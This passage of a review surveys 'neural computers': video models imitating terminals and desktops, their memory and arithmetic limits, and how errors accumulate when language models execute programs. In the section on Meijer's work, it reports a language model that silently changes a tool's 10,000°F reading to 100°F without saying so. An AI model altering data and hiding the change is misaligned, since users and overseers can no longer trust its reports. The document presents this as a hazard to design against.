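All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the prompts and actions come from recordings and no one reacts to what the model shows. Suppose the real folder contains "report.txt" but the model draws "repart.txt". In the recording, the user then opens "report.txt", so the next action still matches the real computer. A live user would type "repart.txt", and the terminal would have to open a file that exists only because of the model's mistake, or display an error about a file it had just listed.

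Open-loop tests therefore can't show whether the terminal stays consistent with its own output, or whether a user can recover from an error. They also don't measure how quickly the terminal responds. CLIGen's tests don't include separate keystrokes, and they end after about five seconds.

Zhuge and colleagues experimented with live data collection. AI agents issued commands in a real shell running in an isolated environment, and a recorder sent the results back to train the video model. They argue that this could reveal rare failures that recordings miss and would let them collect data where the model is weakest. They dropped it from the main experiments because of delays between computing clusters and the difficulty of debugging the system.

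### Arithmetic at the prompt

Arithmetic tests more directly whether the model computes anything, because the right answer doesn't depend on hidden files or settings. Zhuge and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems, drew 100 at random and asked four video models to show the result in a terminal.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wan2.1, before terminal training | 0% |
| CLIGen | 4% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 2% |
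| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 71% |

With 100 problems, a score of 4% is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 10%, so the test doesn't show that CLIGen is better than Veo 3.1. Still, the low score shows that training on about 50,000 recordings of Python mathematics taught CLIGen very little mathematics. Sora 2's score differs from the other three by more than sampling error could explain.

*When Neural Networks Learn to Pretend They're a Computer* attributes arithmetic errors to the training objective. "23 + 45 = 68" and "23 + 45 = 71" look almost the same in pixels, so training a model to minimise pixel error only weakly favours the correct answer. This fits the example of the wrong digit above and is probably part of the explanation. The post also argues that more data and larger models are unlikely to help unless the design separates logic from drawing.

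### From 4% to 83%

The researchers then rewrote the prompts, a step they call reprompting, and CLIGen's score rose from 4% to 83% with no change to its weights. By itself, this result could suggest that the model could already calculate and only needed clearer instructions.

About half of the captions in the arithmetic training data contained the answer. The team included it to teach the video model to draw results reliably. For those clips, the easiest way to reduce the training loss was to copy the number from the caption. A rewritten prompt can also supply the answer, directly or through hints, and the language model that writes it may have done the calculation.

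Zhuge and colleagues released the paper on April 7, 2026. In a revision dated April 20, they interpret the gain as evidence that prompts can steer the model and that it faithfully draws what the prompts specify. They say it is not a clean demonstration of arithmetic inside the network. They still present reprompting as a practical way forward and report that it helped more than the reinforcement learning they tried (training that rewards correct answers), but they give no figures for the reinforcement learning.

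Their cautious reading is right. If the rewritten prompts all contained the answer, CLIGen failed to copy a short number correctly in about one case in six. That would still be useful progress, since the original Wan2.1 produced garbled text in a terminal, but it would be progress in drawing text rather than in computing answers.

A test can distinguish native computation, in which the network works out the answer itself, from copying. For the sum 47 + 38, the test compares the number on the screen under five prompts.

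| Prompt | If the network calculates | If it only copies |
|---|---|---|
| Type "print(47 + 38)" | 85 | Usually a wrong number |
| The same, with a detailed description saying that the screen shows 85 | 85 | 85 |
| The same detailed description with the 85 deleted | 85 | Usually a wrong number |
| The same detailed description with 86 in place of 85 | 85 or 86 | 86 |
| Type "print(47 + 39)" | 86 | Usually a wrong number |

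A prompt that contains 85 can't show whether the network calculated the answer or copied it, because the screen would look the same either way. Deleting the answer tests which happened, and keeping the rest of the detailed wording means that a drop in accuracy can't be due to less specific instructions. The deletion has to include any intermediate results, since "7 plus 8 is 15, carry the 1" reveals most of the answer. Supplying a wrong answer, such as 86, is less conclusive. If the screen still shows 85, the network probably calculated it, but if it shows 86, the network may have followed its instructions even though it can add.

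One sum proves little, and a network could memorise many of the 8,100 possible pairs of two-digit numbers. A proper test needs many unseen problems, including longer numbers with long carries. Zhuge and colleagues recommend that future evaluations separate native from prompt-assisted computation, but they give no score for rewritten prompts with the answer removed.

### Deleting the answer from other models' prompts

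In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on other image and video models. Each task is a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. The six types of task range from copying a string to arithmetic and factual questions. The researchers first gave every model the same instruction, to complete the task on the card. Then they had a language model read the card and write a more detailed prompt, which often contained the answer. Finally, they deleted only the answer from that prompt.

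| Model | Fixed instruction | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Wan 3.0 | 0% | 83.3% | Not tested |
| MiniMax-H3 | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (still images) | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |

Every model given the deletion test dropped to zero or stayed there. Wan 3.0 rose from 0% to 83.3% and CLIGen from 4% to 83%. The similar figures are a coincidence, since the tasks differ, but the mechanism may well be the same. Wan2.2 is closer to CLIGen's starting point and got almost nothing right even with a rewritten prompt. This suggests that terminal training enabled CLIGen to draw an answer from its prompt.

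The models may have scored zero because they didn't understand what to do, rather than because they can't calculate. Several scored 0% even on copying a string printed on the card, and the video models usually left the answer box empty. Chu and colleagues therefore trained four image models specifically to fill in the box. Their accuracy on copying rose to between 80% and 93%, showing that they had learned the format of the task, but their accuracy on arithmetic stayed between 0% and 2%, even for the problems in the training data.

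### What might explain Sora 2

Zhuge and colleagues suggest three explanations for Sora 2's 71% score. Sora 2 may be a stronger model trained on similar data, reinforcement learning may have taught it mathematics, or a language model may work out the answer and add it to the prompt before the video model starts. They favour the third explanation because reprompting had such a large effect on CLIGen. That evidence is indirect, because it shows that supplying the answer would be enough but doesn't show that Sora 2 was given it.

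In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave Sora 2 school mathematics problems and asked it to write out the solution on screen and speak the answer. The spoken answer was right 98.9% of the time, but the answer in the last frame was right only 75.7% of the time. Results were similar on new problems with different numbers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain them. The researchers then examined 115 problems, from mathematics and other subjects, that Sora 2 had answered correctly in both sound and picture. The written solution was completely correct in only 16 of them (13.91%) and unreadable or logically wrong in 43.48%.

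A system that relied on the written steps could hardly get so many right answers from such poor steps. The result fits better with the answer existing before the video is generated. Because no one outside OpenAI can switch off any prompt rewriter in Sora 2, Tong and colleagues tested Wan 2.5, which has a setting for this. Its last frame showed the right answer to 78.4% of the same kind of mathematics problems with the rewriter on, and to none with it off. They say only that the same may be true of Sora 2. Chu and colleagues add that, according to OpenAI's documentation, a language model revises the prompt in the company's image-generation tool, which is a different product.

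*Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025), which compares video models on several kinds of reasoning, reaches a more favourable conclusion. In one Sudoku video, Sora 2 put a question mark in an unknown cell and then moved a 2 to its correct position. The paper takes this as a sign of "genuine algorithmic capability". But one example is weak evidence, and a language model could have described the same movements when rewriting the prompt. Prompt rewriting remains the most likely explanation for the arithmetic score, although only a test with access to Sora 2's internal prompts could settle it.

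### Whether pixels are the obstacle

This leaves open whether a network can learn arithmetic from pictures. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch without a text encoder, captions or a language model. The models read a problem from a small picture and draw the answer on it. Some had to answer in a single frame, while others learned to write intermediate results one frame at a time, using each generated frame as the input for the next.

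With 130 million weights, the step-by-step model solved 88.3% of new arithmetic expressions, while the single-frame model solved 33.2%. On word problems, they solved 78.6% and 1.2%, respectively. In a separate experiment on word problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while the same amount of further training on examples raised it to at most 39.0%. This makes it at least plausible that reinforcement learning helped Sora 2.

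These results count against the claim that a video model needs separate parts for logic and drawing before it can calculate. They also suggest that CLIGen's data lacked execution traces. The pictures that Chu and colleagues used show the working, whereas a recording of Python shows only the question and the result. Their pictures are also small, at 192 by 192 pixels for most tasks. A wrong digit therefore takes up about seven times as large a share of the picture as in the 640-by-384 terminal above, and adds correspondingly more to the training loss.

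The step-by-step models come closer to the neural computer's loop than CLIGen does, because everything they carry forward is in the last frame they drew. But they handle only a narrow set of problems in one fixed font. On the text tasks, the largest model, with 458 million weights, drew at least one wrong character in 3.7% of its steps, even though it started each step from a correct picture. If such errors were independent and the model never corrected them, it would complete ten steps without a mistake about 69% of the time, and a hundred steps about 2%.

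## Video models trained to act as a graphical desktop

A graphical desktop is a harder test for a neural computer than CLIGen's terminal clips. CLIGen received a description of the whole clip in advance, whereas a desktop model has to respond to each mouse movement, click and keystroke as it arrives. Much of the state it must track is also hidden in closed folders and behind other windows.

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a network trained to imitate an Ubuntu Linux desktop with a file manager, a recycle bin, a terminal and the Firefox browser. It generates 18 frames per second, each 512 by 384 pixels, on one data-centre graphics processor. It is closer than CLIGen to the two-step loop that defines a neural computer, because one part of the network updates a state and another draws the screen from that state.

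### A state tracker and a renderer

The state tracker is a recurrent network with 2.2 billion weights, built from two LSTMs. At each frame, the first LSTM takes in the cursor position, mouse buttons and keys, then applies attention to the previous frame. It needs that frame because a real desktop responds with unpredictable delays, and Firefox, for example, can take up to 30 frames to open. The second LSTM processes the result and passes its output back to the first at the next frame. A diffusion model with 263 million weights then draws the screen.

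The LSTMs' state has a fixed size, so a long session needs no more memory than a short one. The team had first tried a transformer, which needed more memory with every frame and eventually ran out.

The renderer also receives a map of the screen with a bright spot at the cursor. The map has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, and for a cursor at pixel (x, y), the value of cell (i, j) is

M(i, j) = exp(−[(i − x/8)² + (j − y/8)²] / 2)

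If the cursor is exactly on a cell's coordinates, that cell gets a value of 1, its neighbour 0.61 and a cell three places away 0.01. Together, the values of several cells give the cursor's position more precisely than marking a single cell, which would locate it only to within 8 pixels.

### Four stages of training

Rivard and colleagues first trained the state tracker alone to predict the next frame, because the renderer did not use the tracker's output when they trained both together from the start. Training the tracker alone gave blurry pictures, since minimising the squared error pushes predictions towards an average of the likely outcomes. They then trained the tracker and renderer together, which made the pictures sharp.

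The third stage dealt with accumulating errors. Until then, the network had always received real frames as input, but in use it receives frames that it generated itself. The researchers therefore replaced the latest real frame with a generated one 5% of the time. Without this stage, picture quality deteriorated rapidly. The last stage lengthened the training sequences from 32 to 64 frames, or about four seconds.

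The training data consisted of 120,000 recordings of random activity and 2,000 recordings of an AI agent using the desktop, each 30 seconds long. When trained on the agent's recordings alone, the model learned to close a window when the cursor merely moved towards the close button, presumably because the agent rarely went there without clicking. Including the random recordings prevented this.

### What NeuralOS gets right and wrong

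NeuralOS draws the cursor an average of 1.6 pixels from the correct position horizontally and 1.4 vertically. An earlier version without a cursor map, trained under slightly different conditions, was off by 130 and 96 pixels, not much better than a random guess.

The model is much less accurate when the screen changes substantially, for example when an application opens. Rivard and colleagues sorted such changes into 73 groups and checked whether the predicted frame fell into the right one. It did in 37.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for always choosing the most common group. This probably understates the model's ability, because a window that closes a few frames late counts as an error even though real delays vary.

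Other errors are harder to excuse. NeuralOS can't reliably show which characters the user types in the terminal, and it sometimes shows the wrong screen when the cursor moves to a "close tab" button without a click. The free disk space it displays also fluctuates. The researchers treat this as a visual artefact, but on a working computer free space shouldn't change when nothing is writing or deleting data.

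### GUIWorld and its training data

Zhuge and colleagues built their own desktop prototype, GUIWorld, by adapting Wan2.1, the video model behind CLIGen. They compared three sets of recordings, two of random mouse and keyboard activity and one of an AI agent pursuing goals.

| Training recordings | Hours | Actions per second | Fréchet video distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0 | – | 149.61 | 0.496 |
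| Random, fast | 400 | 4.18 | 48.17 | 0.695 |
| Random, slow | 1,000 | 1.58 | 20.37 | 0.830 |
| Agent with goals | 110 | 0.10 | 14.72 | 0.885 |

The Fréchet video distance, or FVD, measures how closely a collection of generated clips resembles a collection of real ones. A network trained to recognise videos turns each clip into a list of features. The measure then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the features in the real (r) and generated (g) collections:

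FVD = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½), where the subscript 9 stands for g

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the averages and covariances match.

FVD compares collections of videos, so it doesn't measure whether a particular click had the right effect. Suppose a model opens the calculator when the user clicks the terminal icon, and the terminal when the user clicks the calculator icon. If users click both equally often, the generated collection can look just like the real one and have an FVD close to 0. SSIM would detect the mistake because it compares each generated frame with the matching real frame.

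The agent's 110 hours of recordings gave the best results on both measures, even though they contain only about 40,000 actions and the random recordings contain almost 12 million. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from purposeful actions than from random ones.

Another possible explanation is that a screen is easier to predict when someone acts on it once every ten seconds. If each model was tested on recordings like its own training data, this alone could have improved the agent model's scores. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether all three models shared a test set. The slow random recordings also gave better results than the fast ones, which fits either explanation.

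*StateCraft* (Venturoli, Savov and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that random activity is an inefficient source of data. In recordings of a file manager, 63.9% of transitions changed the screen substantially when software chose actions on visible buttons, icons and menus, compared with 21.3% when the input was blind.

### What 98.7% cursor accuracy measures

GUIWorld's cursor accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model receives the cursor's position. Accuracy was 8.7% with plain coordinates and 13.5% when the coordinates were encoded as waves of different frequencies. In the third version, conventional software drew an arrow at the recorded position on a neutral background for every frame. The model received these pictures along with a mask marking the arrow's pixels, and accuracy rose to 98.7%.

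The last figure therefore mainly shows that the model can copy a cursor from one picture into another. This resembles CLIGen drawing an answer that its prompt already contains, though the help is more legitimate here, since an ordinary desktop also receives mouse input from a device and doesn't have to infer where the user is pointing. NeuralOS gets similar help from its map. Both prototypes suggest that networks can place a small object accurately when they receive its location as a picture, but have difficulty converting coordinates into a place on the screen.

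Still, the recorded cursor positions already include some of an operating system's work. A mouse usually sends movements, and the operating system turns them into positions by adding them up, adjusting for acceleration and keeping the cursor on the screen. A model that places the cursor correctly on a button may also fail to show the right result when the button is clicked.

### Four ways of feeding actions to the model

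Zhuge and colleagues also tested where information about clicks and keystrokes should enter GUIWorld's transformer. They trained one model for each method and measured quality over the 15 frames (one second) after each action. LPIPS in the table measures how much two pictures differ in the features that an image-recognition network computes from them, so lower is better.

| Method | How actions enter | SSIM | LPIPS | FVD |
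|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | They modify the compressed video before it reaches the transformer | 0.746 | 0.251 | 33.4 |
| Contextual | They become extra tokens that the transformer processes alongside the picture | 0.813 | 0.190 | 24.8 |
| Residual | A side network adds a correction after some layers | 0.857 | 0.138 | 18.8 |
| Internal | Some layers contain an extra attention step that looks up the actions | 0.863 | 0.141 | 14.5 |

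The researchers stopped training the external version about halfway through because its early results were poor, and they include it only as a rough reference. Its low score could reflect the shorter training as well as the method. Among the other three versions, the residual and internal methods clearly did better than the contextual one. It is less clear which of those two is better, because each leads on at least one measure and each was trained only once.

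Describing an action as a unit, such as "type ls -l", worked slightly better than listing individual key presses. It lowered FVD from 16.6 to 14.5 in the internal version, but on-screen text remained smeared and multi-step interactions still failed.

### A convincing screen and a correct state

All these measures cover only what is on the screen, so a model can score well with no record of what is in a closed folder.

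Rivard and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of the same actions on NeuralOS and on a real desktop. With clips of up to 20 seconds, people identified the real desktop only slightly more often than chance. When Venturoli and colleagues retrained NeuralOS on their file-manager recordings, its SSIM was 0.85 for the whole frame but only 0.15 for the text in the main pane, where the file names are. This test is somewhat unfair to NeuralOS because the retraining used only about 1% as many frames as the original training set, but as with the terminal, the overall score can be high even when the text is wrong.

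Suppose a user writes a shopping list, saves it as "list.txt" in the Documents folder and closes the editor. While the editor is open, a model can copy the text from the previous frame. Once the editor closes, the file is no longer on the screen, so the model has to keep its name, folder and exact contents somewhere else. If the user deleted a line after saving and then closed the editor without saving again, the line must reappear when the file is reopened. A model that remembered only the last picture of the document would leave that line out.

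A model that carries forward only recent frames loses the file once the frames showing it drop out of its context. NeuralOS has to store the information in its two LSTMs, which together hold 16,384 numbers, or 32 kilobytes at 16 bits each, for all files and hidden windows combined. Training also does little to make the network retain this information, because a file reopened after more than 64 frames never affected the training error.

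Rivard and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem. They created a folder in Documents, closed the file manager and later reopened it. The training data included 500 examples with an 8-frame delay and 500 in which nobody created a folder.

| Delay | Folder appears when the user created one | No folder appears when the user created none |
|---|---|---|
| 64 frames (4 seconds) | 52% | 97% |
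| 128 frames (9 seconds) | 60% | 100% |
| 256 frames (17 seconds) | 62% | 98% |

The researchers conclude that the model can mostly recall whether the folder exists. It does remember something, since it almost never showed a folder that nobody had created, and its memory lasted longer than its training sequences. But a created folder disappeared in 38% to 48% of cases. The results don't get worse with longer delays, so the failures probably come from storing or drawing the folder, not from gradual forgetting. The folder was also always called "New Folder", so the model had to remember only one bit, whether it existed, while a shopping list of 100 characters takes about 800 bits in an ordinary text file.

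Venturoli and colleagues lengthened the test and used randomly generated folders. The model opens a folder, visits others for 32 to 512 actions and returns. The score is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the folder's appearance on the first and second visits, and two unrelated folders score about 0.5. Most existing models scored between 0.5 and 0.6, so the folder they returned to was hardly more like the original than an unrelated one.

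### Memory in game and world models

Models that simulate interactive games seem to stay stable for much longer. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes GameNGen, an image-generation model that people can play as the shooting game Doom. At first, accumulating errors degraded the picture after 20 to 30 frames, even when the player stood still. The researchers then added varying amounts of noise to the earlier frames during training and gave the model the noise level as an input. The model learned to correct faults in the frames it received, and the game remained stable for several minutes.

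GameNGen receives only its last 64 frames and the corresponding actions, a little over three seconds of history. It can still keep track of health and ammunition for much longer because both are displayed on the screen and the model can copy them from one frame to the next. But a room that the player left a minute ago no longer appears in any of those 64 frames.

Human raters could not distinguish three-second clips of GameNGen from clips of the real game, even when the clips were taken after five to ten minutes of play. This shows that the picture doesn't deteriorate over that time, but three seconds is too short to reveal that a room has changed since the player's last visit. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often recognise its output within a few seconds.

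Later world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generate many kinds of environment instead of one game. Researchers have also given world models longer memories by storing past frames, compressed versions of them or three-dimensional maps. Venturoli and colleagues point out that most of these memories hold static content and don't register changes that happen out of view. Such a memory may be enough for revisiting a building, but on a desktop, deleting a file changes the contents of the recycle bin while the bin is closed, which makes a stored image of its contents out of date.

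| System | What it carries forward | Longest reported test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen (2024) | The last 64 frames and actions | 5 to 10 minutes of play | Raters can't distinguish three-second clips from the real game |
| NeuralOS (2025) | A recurrent state | 256 frames, or 17 seconds | A created folder reappears 62% of the time |
| StateCraft (2026) | A written record and recent frames | 512 actions | A revisited folder has an SSIM near 0.9 with its first appearance |

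Of the three results, GameNGen's covers the most time but is the weakest test of memory. None of them shows that a system can keep a user's document intact through a working day.

### Keeping the state outside the video model

StateCraft scores 0.9 because it keeps a separate record of folders and files. A language model updates the record after each action, and the video model draws the current view from it. The test supplies the file names on the first visit but not on later ones. But the score measures only whether the folder looks the same on both visits, so a folder with the same wrong contents each time would also score well.

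A correct record doesn't guarantee a correct screen either. When Venturoli and colleagues edited the record directly, the screen changed to match in 81% of cases, but in only 48% when the edit added a new item to an empty part of the window. People must also specify in advance what kinds of things the record can contain.

Other recent systems divide the work similarly. *Oneira* (2026) describes a world model in which a coding agent and a conventional engine update a table, and a video model draws the result. *Solaris* (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface from the company Runway in which a language model holds the state of the session. When participants in a user study were asked which response followed the instruction better, they chose Solaris's in 62% of comparisons and a coded interface's in 25%. The study didn't test whether Solaris kept information correctly, and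 Runway lists legible text and long sessions among the unsolved problems.

These designs make memory more reliable by not keeping the files in the learned state. StateCraft's record is an ordinary data structure that a program can store exactly, so its good score supports combining networks with conventional memory more than it supports replacing that memory.

### Testing a desktop that someone is using

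GUIWorld's tests use recorded actions, as CLIGen's do. In a closed-loop test, a person or an AI agent would choose each action based on the generated screen. The tasks should depend on things not shown on the screen, such as reopening a saved file, finding a renamed folder by another route or recovering a deleted file from the recycle bin.

The tester would need to check the exact text against a log of the user's actions, since the log determines which files should exist and what they should contain. Varying the delay and the number of files would show how much the machine can hold and for how long. The test should also include cases where the user created nothing, and no prompt should resupply the contents when the user returns. If a record outside the neural network holds the files, the result applies to the whole system and not to the network alone.

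*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested imitations of mobile apps in a closed loop. The language model GPT-5.5 acted as the user in 200 tasks, each with a series of milestones. Some of the tested models generated images, and others wrote code that a browser rendered as a screen.

The image model Flux.2-dev scored 92.1 out of 100 for usable-looking screens but only 1.0 for progress through the milestones. GPT Image 2 scored 100 and 43.9. GPT-5.5 had the highest progress score, 70.9, when it wrote code with access to up to three earlier screens and actions. That score may be too favourable, because GPT-5.5 also served as the user and the judge. The researchers checked runs by hand and found errors such as a wrong selection or a lost saved setting, even in runs that scored well for consistency.

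They also examined 200 failed runs from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. About 42% failed mainly because the model lacked knowledge of how the app should behave, 33% because small errors accumulated and 25% because it lost information such as typed text or a saved item. Better memory alone would therefore not fix most of these failures.

A search in October 2026 found no comparable test of a neural desktop. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts screens from Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but only to help an agent choose its next action. The agent doesn't go on to work in the predicted screen. People can use NeuralOS live in a public demonstration, but the published comparison of those sessions with a real desktop tests only which one looks real. Fu and colleagues leave desktops and file systems to future work.

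## How language models behave when they execute programs over long and repeated runs

No one has yet measured how well a neural desktop keeps working over thousands of user actions. Language models offer better evidence about long runs, because researchers can have them carry out a procedure written as text and compare each result with a real computer's.

### The prompt as a program

*Virtual Machinations* (Meijer, *ACM Queue*, 2024) uses the term "neural computer" for a language model connected to conventional software. The prompt acts as the program, and the context (the text the model can read at one time) serves as working memory. When the context is too small, the software fetches relevant passages from a database, much as an operating system moves data between disk and memory.

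External tools are this computer's instruction set. For example, to find out the weather, the model writes a tool call. A program that Meijer calls the reasoning engine then interrupts the model, runs the tool, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. Meijer compares the model to a branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction comes next. Unlike a branch predictor, which works on an existing program, the model makes up the program as it goes along.

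The model can also change the data. In Meijer's example, a weather tool returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto, and the model reports 100°F, a more plausible figure, without mentioning the change. This would hide a broken sensor. His solution is to let the model handle only the names of values. The engine stores the result under a name such as @weatherPaloAlto and puts the value into the final answer without showing it to the model. Processor instructions likewise name the registers that hold their data.

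This arrangement makes storage reliable by moving it out of the network, as StateCraft does for a desktop. Most experiments on long runs instead keep every value in text that the model reads and writes.

### How quickly small errors add up

Suppose each step of a run is right with probability p and errors are independent of each other. All n steps are then right with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success rate s is

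n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |
| 99.9999% | 693,147 |

To have a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model must have an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step, and a 99% chance requires about 1 in 100 million. A million steps is a realistic run length for a neural computer, since NeuralOS would generate that many frames in about 15 hours.

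*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that small improvements matter more than they seem to. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it allows runs ten times as long.

They then tested real models on a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, then "river", "chair", "river" should give totals of 12, 7 and 19.

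Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, even without writing out their reasoning. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history and varied the share of wrong answers in it. When the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text matters. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is likely because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with more of them.

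Larger models had the same problem. Several with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer avoided the problem, staying just as accurate even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

Reasoning also allowed much longer runs within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, while large models without written reasoning reached no more than six. If GPT-5's accuracy per step was constant, it made about one error in 9,800 steps. However, adding is easier than running most programs, because the order doesn't matter and a model can add the numbers in groups.

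### When errors are not independent

The formula is too optimistic if accuracy falls during a run. If the error rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over 693 steps, the chance of an error-free run is about 25%, compared with 50% if the rate stays at 0.1%. Self-conditioning doesn't affect this figure, because it starts only after the first mistake. But it matters to users who could tolerate a few errors, because it makes a run that has gone wrong likely to get worse.

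The formula is too pessimistic if errors are concentrated in some runs. Suppose half of all runs are flawless and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per step. The average error rate is 0.1%, but the chance of completing 693 steps without an error is 62%. At 6,930 steps it is still 50%, compared with 0.1% if errors were independent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

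*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with each step combining two earlier values. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. If all the models had made errors at the same constant rate per step, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95. Actual accuracy was probably much higher because some models failed at any length while others were far more accurate than average.

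The models rarely recovered from a wrong answer. Giving them credit for any later correct answer raised the average score by only 0.03 percentage points. They also had trouble with memory, as accuracy fell by about 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back.

### A model trained on execution traces

Training on execution traces can help networks handle longer runs. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model (CWM), a network with 32 billion weights whose training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace alternates between a line of the program and the values of the variables after that line. If a function receives x = 3 and its first line is "y = x + 1", the trace shows x = 3, then the line, then y = 4.

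Training on traces clearly helps models predict what a program will output. Meta tested this on a smaller version with 8 billion weights, and adding traces to its training raised its score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, a result cited in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026). CRUXEval is a set of short Python functions whose output the model must predict. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), training another 8-billion-weight model on the outputs alone raised its score from 37.8% to 49.3%, and training on traces raised it much more.

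Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied where the full CWM still fails. The model got 85.0% of CRUXEval right when it had to simulate each program. Excluding runs that exceeded the token limit, 73% of its failures involved text, although only 46% of the outputs were text. On programs that chained five functions working on numbers, lists or other non-text data, all 70 of its answers were right.

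With functions that transform text, errors accumulated much faster than the formula predicts. CWM applied single functions correctly 95.3% of the time, so if errors were independent, it would get 79% of five-function chains right, but it got only 25% right. Rahmani attributes this to how the model splits text into tokens. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they belong to different tokens, so the model may fail to find them. An ordinary program compares text character by character, so it doesn't have this problem.

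Rahmani also tested longer runs with a program that repeatedly rearranges the values of five variables, much like the task of tracking five cups. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Most of its failures came from copying the wrong next line of the program into its trace, rather than calculating a step wrongly. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, CWM got the final values right in 90% of runs of 128 steps. If errors are equally likely at every step, that is about one error in 1,200 steps.

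A conventional processor uses a program counter to fetch exactly the right instruction at each step. Software around a language model could do the same for a program without branches. If the program has branches, the software must also read the program's state to know which line comes next, so it takes over more of the work that a neural computer would do itself.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

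Long runs were also central to a dispute about whether language models can reason. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on this and similar puzzles. The ordinary models did at least about as well on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. The researchers saw the failure on hard puzzles as a fundamental limitation that reasoning only delays. In another test, models could fail even when the prompt contained the complete solution procedure.

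*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the scoring could count a limit on output length as a failure of reasoning. It also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

Failures on the unsolvable puzzles should not count against the models, since no model could have passed. Output limits matter for large stacks in the Tower of Hanoi. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens per move the answer would be more than twice as long as CWM's context. But eight disks take only 255 moves, so an output limit is a poor explanation for failures at that size.

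A constant error rate can explain much of the sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument. The models follow the right plan for many moves before they fail, which suggests that the errors come from carrying out the plan rather than choosing it. This is a reasonable defence of the models' ability to reason, but not of their use as neural computers, whose main job is to carry out procedures that someone has already worked out.

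### Results on models from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, without letting them run any code. In each case, the model had to predict the program's output for two inputs, one that gave a short run and one that gave a longer run. For the longer run, it also had to state the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after the loop. In one program, the short run goes through the loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times.

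| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

These scores are impressive for a system that only reads the program, though they fall sharply without written reasoning. But a model can often predict a program's output without tracking the values the program holds as it runs, perhaps by recognising what the program is for. A neural computer needs those values because the user's next action may depend on any of them.

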